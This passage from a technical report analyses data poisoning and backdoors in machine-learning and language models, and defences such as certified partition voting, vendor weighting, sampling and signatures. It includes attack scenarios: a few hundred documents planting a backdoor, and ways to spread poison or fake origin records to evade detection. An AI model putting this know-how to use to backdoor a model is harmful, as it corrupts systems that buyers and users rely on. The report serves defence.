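The score identifies extreme images better than it ranks ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen images of one class, its correlation with the main attack's success was only −0.14, and it did not predict success consistently on a dataset with 200 classes. The attacker also knew the training set and the model's design, which a vendor's contractor normally would not.

Theory offers little protection for a test item that the attacker has chosen to target. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who knows the test item and may replace a fraction α of the training items. If some rule in the class makes no mistakes, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of order dα, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Kearns and Li's floor for untargeted attacks is only about α. At α = 0.000025, with constants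 dropped, dα reaches 1 when d is 40,000. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) shows that a suitable learner can tolerate targeted poisoning if the number of bad items grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant 250 documents would meet this condition. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' results, because they used ordinary training. The theorem also counts errors over test items from the target distribution, where prompts with a hidden trigger almost never occur, so a model could fail on every such prompt and still satisfy the theorem. Protecting one particular prompt requires a defence that certifies predictions individually.

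### Averages that a backdoor leaves intact

The estimates that Qiao and Valiant designed their theorem for remain accurate. If 2 million of a vendor's 10 million documents are in French, 250 bad documents can change that share by at most 0.0025 percentage points. Average accuracy also changes little. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight benchmarks. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and a clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

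The fraction of bad data is still the right thing to count for average quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different shares, α, of corrupted text. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of α. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with α, the harm is normally proportional to α². At α = 0.000025, that is a constant times less than one part in a billion. However, the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. One version of their theoretical model allows an exponent of 0.6, which would give a constant times 0.0017 at the same α. Their experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so figures for such small shares are extrapolations.

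### What a nearly clean vendor can do

A limit on the fraction of bad items is the wrong constraint for a backdoor attack. Suppose 100 vendors each deliver 10 million documents, and one of them plants 250 bad ones. With ε = 0.01, the adversary's term ε/√n is about three millionths. The bad vendor's delivery is 99.9975 percent clean, and only one document in four million in the pool is bad. The buyer can't tell from these figures whether the model will learn the backdoor. Doubling the number of honest vendors would roughly halve the fraction of bad documents, but the pool would still contain all 250.

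Fine-tuning may require even fewer poisoned items. In the earlier example of a vendor with 200 accounts that each write 50 items, two accounts could supply 100 poisoned items, more than the 50 to 90 that were enough to switch GPT-3.5-turbo's language. One person with two rented accounts could therefore plant a simple backdoor if reviewers missed the items.

Once the buyer has shuffled the data, the 250 documents have the same effect on the model whether they came from one vendor or from all 100, but their origin matters for detection. If one vendor supplied them all, the trigger appears 250 times in that vendor's data and nowhere else, which chance cannot explain. The discrepancy filter misses this because it uses the same threshold for all events, and that threshold has to allow for chance variation in common events, which is far larger than in rare ones.

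A buyer who counted the right string would spot the vendor immediately, but the buyer doesn't know which string to count. Honest vendors also have many strings that the others lack, such as product names and page footers. If the attacker spreads the documents so that each vendor has two or three, even counting the right string would not single out any vendor.

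## Choosing what a defence counts: items, vendors or upstream origins

A buyer who does not know which trigger to look for can still limit how much a few bad items affect any one answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote. The margin of the vote gives a certificate, which is a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter the answer. Unlike the earlier theorems, which bound average harm, a certificate covers the particular prompt a user typed, even if it contains a hidden trigger.

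### How a vote certifies an answer

The method has four steps:

1. Use a hash of each item's content to assign the item to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Put the user's question to all k models and return the most common answer.
4. Subtract the votes for the runner-up from the votes for the winner. Half of this margin, rounded down, is the number of parts that an attacker could control without changing the result. If ties go to the runner-up, subtract one vote from the margin first.

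Suppose 70 of 100 models give one answer and 30 give another. An attacker who controls 19 parts can switch at most 19 votes, which leaves the original answer ahead by 51 to 49. With 20 parts, the attacker can force a tie. The answer therefore survives any changes to any 19 parts, even if the buyer doesn't know which ones.

The buyer can compute this certificate from data that is already poisoned. If at most 19 parts contain bad items, a vote among models trained on a clean version of the data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

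Levine and Feizi count an altered item as two changes, a removal and an addition, because its new content may send it to a different part, so a margin that covers 19 added items covers only 9 altered ones.

The certificate is also pessimistic because it assumes that one bad item can switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for attacks that only change labels. It calculates how many wrong labels each model can tolerate, which gives stronger guarantees with far fewer parts, but the exact calculation works only for very wide networks. When nothing is known about the individual models, there may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each model needs as little data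 as possible to learn, but this depends on a conjecture that the paper does not prove in general.

Voting between separate models avoids a weakness of robust training on pooled data. *The poison of dimensionality* studies linear and logistic regression in which training replaces the average gradient with a robust alternative, such as the geometric median. If there are enough honest items and they are spread equally in all directions, attackers can make almost any set of parameters they choose a point where training stops. This requires the number of parameters to be at least 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to poisoned items. With one poisoned item per 100 honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters, which is small for a modern model.

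### Three attacks on the same vote

The buyer doesn't have to split the data by item. It could put each vendor's whole delivery in one part, or keep everything from one upstream origin together. To compare these choices, suppose that 100 vendors deliver 10,000 items each, that the buyer trains 100 models, and that they vote 70 to 30. Consider three attacks:

- A hostile vendor delivers 10,000 bad items.
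- Rogue workers at 60 vendors add ten bad items each, 600 in total.
- A corrupted website supplies the same ten bad items to 60 vendors.

The table shows how many parts each attack reaches. The vote survives if the number is 19 or less.

| Attack | Split by item | Split by vendor | Split by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile vendor | All 100 | **1** | **1**, if its origin records are true |
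| Rogue workers at 60 vendors | Nearly all 100 | 60 | About 45 |
| One website feeding 60 vendors | **At most 10** if the copies are exact, nearly all 100 if each vendor rewords them | 60 | **1** |

Splitting by item does badly against the hostile vendor because hashing scatters its 10,000 items over every part. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to certificates that count items. They work on federated learning, in which participants keep their own data and send model updates to a central server. A single malicious participant can poison any number of its items, so *FLCert* splits by participant instead. In one of their experiments, 1,000 participants in 500 groups trained models to read handwritten digits. Even if 100 participants were malicious, the vote would provably classify at least 81 percent of test images correctly.

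Exact copies from the website have the same hash, so splitting by item sends them to the same part. Removing duplicates would similarly leave one copy. Once vendors reword the items, splitting by item no longer keeps them together, but splitting by origin still does if the records name the website. Each origin is assigned to one of the 100 parts by hash. The rogue workers' items have 60 separate origins, which land in about 45 parts because some share a part by chance.

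The rogue workers therefore defeat all three splits, although they supply only 0.06 percent of the data. Splitting by item could withstand them if the buyer used more parts. If the buyer trained 2,000 models on about 500 items each, a vote of 1,601 to 399 would survive all 600 added items. This would not work against the hostile vendor, because surviving 10,000 added items would require more than 20,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 items.

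A buyer that is unsure which attack to expect could train two sets of models, one split by vendor and one by origin. If both sets certify the same answer, the buyer can rely on it as long as either the number of bad vendors or the number of bad origins is within its limit. This doubles the computation and doesn't help against the rogue workers, who exceed both limits.

The buyer could also put all vendors that use the same file-transfer tool into one part, so that a breach of the tool affects only one vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a variant called Temporal Aggregation, which trains models on data from different periods. It protects against attacks that start late or don't last long, such as one by an intruder who has access to a vendor for a week.

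Some items have more than one origin. A question may come from a website and its answer from a chatbot. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the certificates to linked data, in which changing one object can affect several parts. The margin has to cover every part that the object could affect. If each origin can affect two parts, a vote that survives changes to 19 parts survives the corruption of only nine origins.

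### Attacks that exceed the certificate

An attack can reach more parts than the certificate covers and still fail, because a few bad items may not be enough to corrupt a model. Wang and Feizi tested this by planting a backdoor, triggered by a black square, in ImageNet64, a set of 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A vote of 16 models can certify an answer against at most eight changes. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor still worked on only 23 percent of test images under that vote, compared with 70 percent when one model trained on all the data.

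Each of the 16 models saw about two of the poisoned images. Wang and Feizi found that a backdoor often gets weaker when the dataset shrinks and the share of poison stays the same, because the number of poisoned examples falls. This fits the results of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 poisoned documents, if split among 100 models, would give each model only two or three.

The effect disappears when many images are poisoned. With 1,281 poisoned images, the same backdoor worked 99 percent of the time with or without the vote.

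### Vendors with different specialities

Splitting by vendor causes a problem when no vendor covers the whole subject. A model trained only on French documents and another trained only on chemistry problems will not cast useful votes on each other's topics.

Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CARVY-FL* with 100 simulated participants, each with 50 images of only two of the ten digits. They formed 20 groups in three ways and trained one model per group. When each group contained participants with the same two digits, the models' vote was right on only 26.7 percent of test images, even without an attack. Random groups reached 89.7 percent, and groups that deliberately mixed all five types of participant reached 90.2 percent.

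Mixing made a larger difference to the certificates. The mixed groups provably classified more than 80 percent of images correctly with up to five malicious participants, compared with two for random groups. However, Nakada and colleagues infer each participant's type from its updates, so a malicious participant could disguise its type to influence which group it joins.

A data buyer could mix specialities in the same way, but each part would then contain several vendors. If 100 vendors are split into 20 parts, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most ten hostile vendors in different parts, compared with 50 if each vendor had its own part.

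### Accuracy, cost and the largest certified models

Each model learns from only a small share of the data, which lowers its accuracy. Levine and Feizi's results show how much the loss depends on the task. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of changes that can be made while the vote still classifies half of the test images correctly.

| Data | What the attacker changes | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
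|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Whole items | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole items | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole items | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

A defence that uses more models can certify against more changes, but only if the models are accurate enough for their predictions to agree. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the number of changes withstood.

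The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the data. This assumption suits a buyer that supplies its own documents and pays vendors to label them.

Splitting the training data reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet64, Wang and Feizi's single model was right 52.5 percent of the time. Splitting the data among three voting models reduced this to 35.9 percent, and splitting it among 16 reduced it to 18.3 percent. The vote was only moderately more accurate than one of its models, so a buyer can estimate the loss by training just one model on one part.

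Training does not have to take longer. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for smaller parts, which cut the total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 hours with 16 models. Classifying 50,000 images went from about 15 seconds to about two minutes, because every model has to run.

Language models add another difficulty because each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes an early token, a certificate for a later one no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next, so the security of a response is limited by its least secure token.

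In one test, they split 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on each. The models' vote picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but would require far more hardware.

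If 100 vendors had each supplied an equal share of the 50,000 examples, a single hostile vendor would control 500, more than the 249 covered.

Qwen1.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model with such certificates. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of it on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers. Against one changed example, ordinary voting certified the first token of 92 percent of responses, and the first six tokens of a response on average. Against nine changed examples, it certified the first token of 23 percent. Run-off Election, which adds a second round of voting between the two leading tokens, raised that to 54 percent.

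These certificates cover only the preference data. Poison in the pretraining data would be in all 20 copies, so the vote could not remove it. To certify pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain each copy on a separate part of the data.

The certificates understated the protection in practice. Ghitu and Wicker ran an attack that altered 10 percent of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla. In the worst case, it succeeded 49 percent of the time against a single model and 6 percent against the vote.

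### When some data is known to be dirtier

Voting treats all parts alike, but a buyer may have reason to trust some data more than the rest. Chaudhuri and colleagues work out how much of the less trusted data to use when each item has its own probability of corruption. For estimating an average of bounded values, such as the share of documents in French, the best achievable squared error is of order

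min over t of 1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of items whose corruption rate is at most t. The buyer picks a cutoff t, discards every item with a higher rate and averages the rest. A higher cutoff keeps more items, which reduces the sampling error 1/N(t), but lets in more corruption, which raises t².

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 carefully checked items with a corruption rate of 0.001 and a million cheap ones with a rate of 0.05. Using only the checked items gives

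1/10,000 + 0.001² ≈ 0.0001,

a typical error of about 0.01. Using everything gives

1/1,010,000 + 0.05² ≈ 0.0025,

a typical error of about 0.05. The buyer should therefore discard 99 percent of its data. The cheap items would be worth including only if their rate were below about 0.01. Giving them a smaller weight instead of discarding them doesn't help here, because the weights that minimise Chaudhuri and colleagues' bound give the cheap items no weight at all.

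The answer can differ when the buyer estimates many quantities at once. For the average of normally distributed data in d dimensions, the bound has d/N(t) in place of 1/N(t). With d = 1,000, the checked items alone give a squared error of order 0.1, while all the data together gives about 0.0035, so the cheap data is well worth keeping. Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for this case differ by a factor of up to √d, so the best cutoff is less certain. Training a large model is probably more like this case than like estimating one average, so a buyer shouldn't apply the simple rule to it directly.

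The buyer needs only upper limits on the rates, correct to within a constant factor, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating them from past performance. But the model requires items to go bad independently. A hijacked vendor breaks this assumption, because all its items can go bad at once. Suppose corruption moves an item's value by 1. If each of a vendor's many items has an independent 5 percent chance of going bad, the average moves by about 0.05 and the squared error is about 0.0025. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that all of them go bad together, the expected squared error is 0.05, or about 20 times as much.

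### Comparing vendors with trusted data

Instead of guessing corruption rates, a buyer can measure how far each vendor's data differs from a small set that it trusts. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compute the discrepancy d_i between vendor i and the trusted set, then choose weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i d_i + λ√(Σ w_i²/n_i),

where n_i is the number of items from vendor i. The sum on the left favours vendors whose data resembles the trusted set. The square root favours spreading the weight over as many items as possible. The constant λ balances the two, and the buyer sets it by testing different values on the trusted data. Finally, the buyer trains one model on all the data, counting each vendor's items according to its weight.

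Calculating the exact discrepancy between two datasets is impractical for large models, but Konstantinov and Lampert approximate it for simple yes-or-no classifiers. They flip the labels in one dataset and train a classifier on both. If the classifier does well, some rule fits one dataset and fails on the other, so the discrepancy is large.

This method doesn't need an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert tested it on animal photographs, with one trusted set of 500 images and 59 other sources of the same size. They damaged some of the sources in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images, and repeated the test for 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals. With 50 of the 59 sources damaged, the method did significantly better than training on all the data in 468 of the 510 combinations of damage type and question, and better than training on the trusted set alone in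 442. It was never significantly worse than either alternative.

All of these sources were either clean or thoroughly damaged. A few bad items in a large delivery are much harder to detect. Ten bad items among 10,000 change the average loss by at most 0.001, while the sampling error of a trusted set of 500 items is about 1/√500, or 0.045. To reduce that error to 0.001, the buyer would need about a million trusted items, and with that many it would have little need for the vendor's 10,000.

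Even if the comparison revealed the ten bad items, the method could only reduce the weight of the whole delivery, including the 9,990 good ones. The double-trimming algorithm can discount individual items, but only if their gradients stand out from the rest of the delivery.

### Inspecting a sample

A buyer could also read some of the data. Take the earlier delivery of 10 million documents, 250 of them bad. The chance that s random documents include at least one bad one is

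1 − (1 − 0.000025)^s,

which reaches 95 percent when s is about 120,000. At one minute per document, that is 2,000 hours of reading, roughly a year's work for one person. A sample of 1,000 documents would find a bad one only 2.5 percent of the time.

This assumes that the reader recognises every bad document. If the reader misses half of them, the sample has to be twice as large.

Finding one bad document does not remove the other 249, but it may give the buyer a string to search for. If all the bad documents share a trigger, a computer can find the rest in minutes.

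Inspection is more practical when the poison is concentrated and the buyer knows who wrote each item. The earlier vendor has 200 accounts that write 50 items each. If every item from one account is bad, a buyer sampling at random must read about 600 of the 10,000 items to have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. If the vendor records which account wrote each item, the buyer can instead read one item per account and is certain to find a bad one within 200 items.

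### What signatures and origin records prove

Such records are part of an item's provenance, the documented history of where it came from and who handled it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends several ways to protect this history. According to a summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the guide advises organisations to verify third-party data when it arrives, consider using cryptographic signatures and hashes, and require certifications from data providers. For web data, the guide also suggests counting how many pages repeat a claim, as Carlini and colleagues proposed.

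A vendor signs a delivery by computing its hash and encrypting the result with a private key. The buyer uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature matches the files it received. A match proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. If an intruder changes even one item after signing, the check will fail.

A signature doesn't show whether the data was sound before it was signed. If a rogue worker writes ten bad items before the vendor signs, the signature is still valid. A hostile owner can sign a delivery made up entirely of bad items, and an intruder who steals the private key can sign anything. The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM similarly used the project's own publishing credentials.

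Vendors also depend on software that a signature on the data doesn't cover. In October 2025, Australia's cyber security agency and agencies from seven other countries published guidance on AI supply chains (ASD's ACSC, 2025). They list training data alongside models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and warn that each may contain vulnerabilities. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that the US National Security Agency released guidance on the same subject in March 2026. A buyer that lists failure sets will already have asked which software each vendor uses.

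Origin records have a similar weakness. A record of which website an item came from is only the vendor's claim, unless the buyer can check it against an independent copy or the website itself signed the item. Even a correct record doesn't prove that the page was accurate when the vendor copied it.

False records can also defeat a vote that is split by origin. In the earlier example, the hostile vendor reached only one part because all its items had the same origin on record. If it attributed them to a few hundred invented websites, they would reach most of the 100 parts. The buyer can prevent this by recording the vendor as the origin of any item whose origin it cannot verify.

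Splitting by vendor is safer in this respect because the buyer knows who delivered each item. But one person can run several companies, and each counts as a separate vendor. Cao and colleagues assign participants to groups by a user ID that cannot change after registration, which stops an attacker from switching groups but not from registering many times. In the 70-to-30 vote, someone who set up 20 small vendors, each with its own key and valid signatures, could force a tie. Signatures cannot prove who owns and runs a vendor, so the buyer has to find that out another way to rule out this attack.
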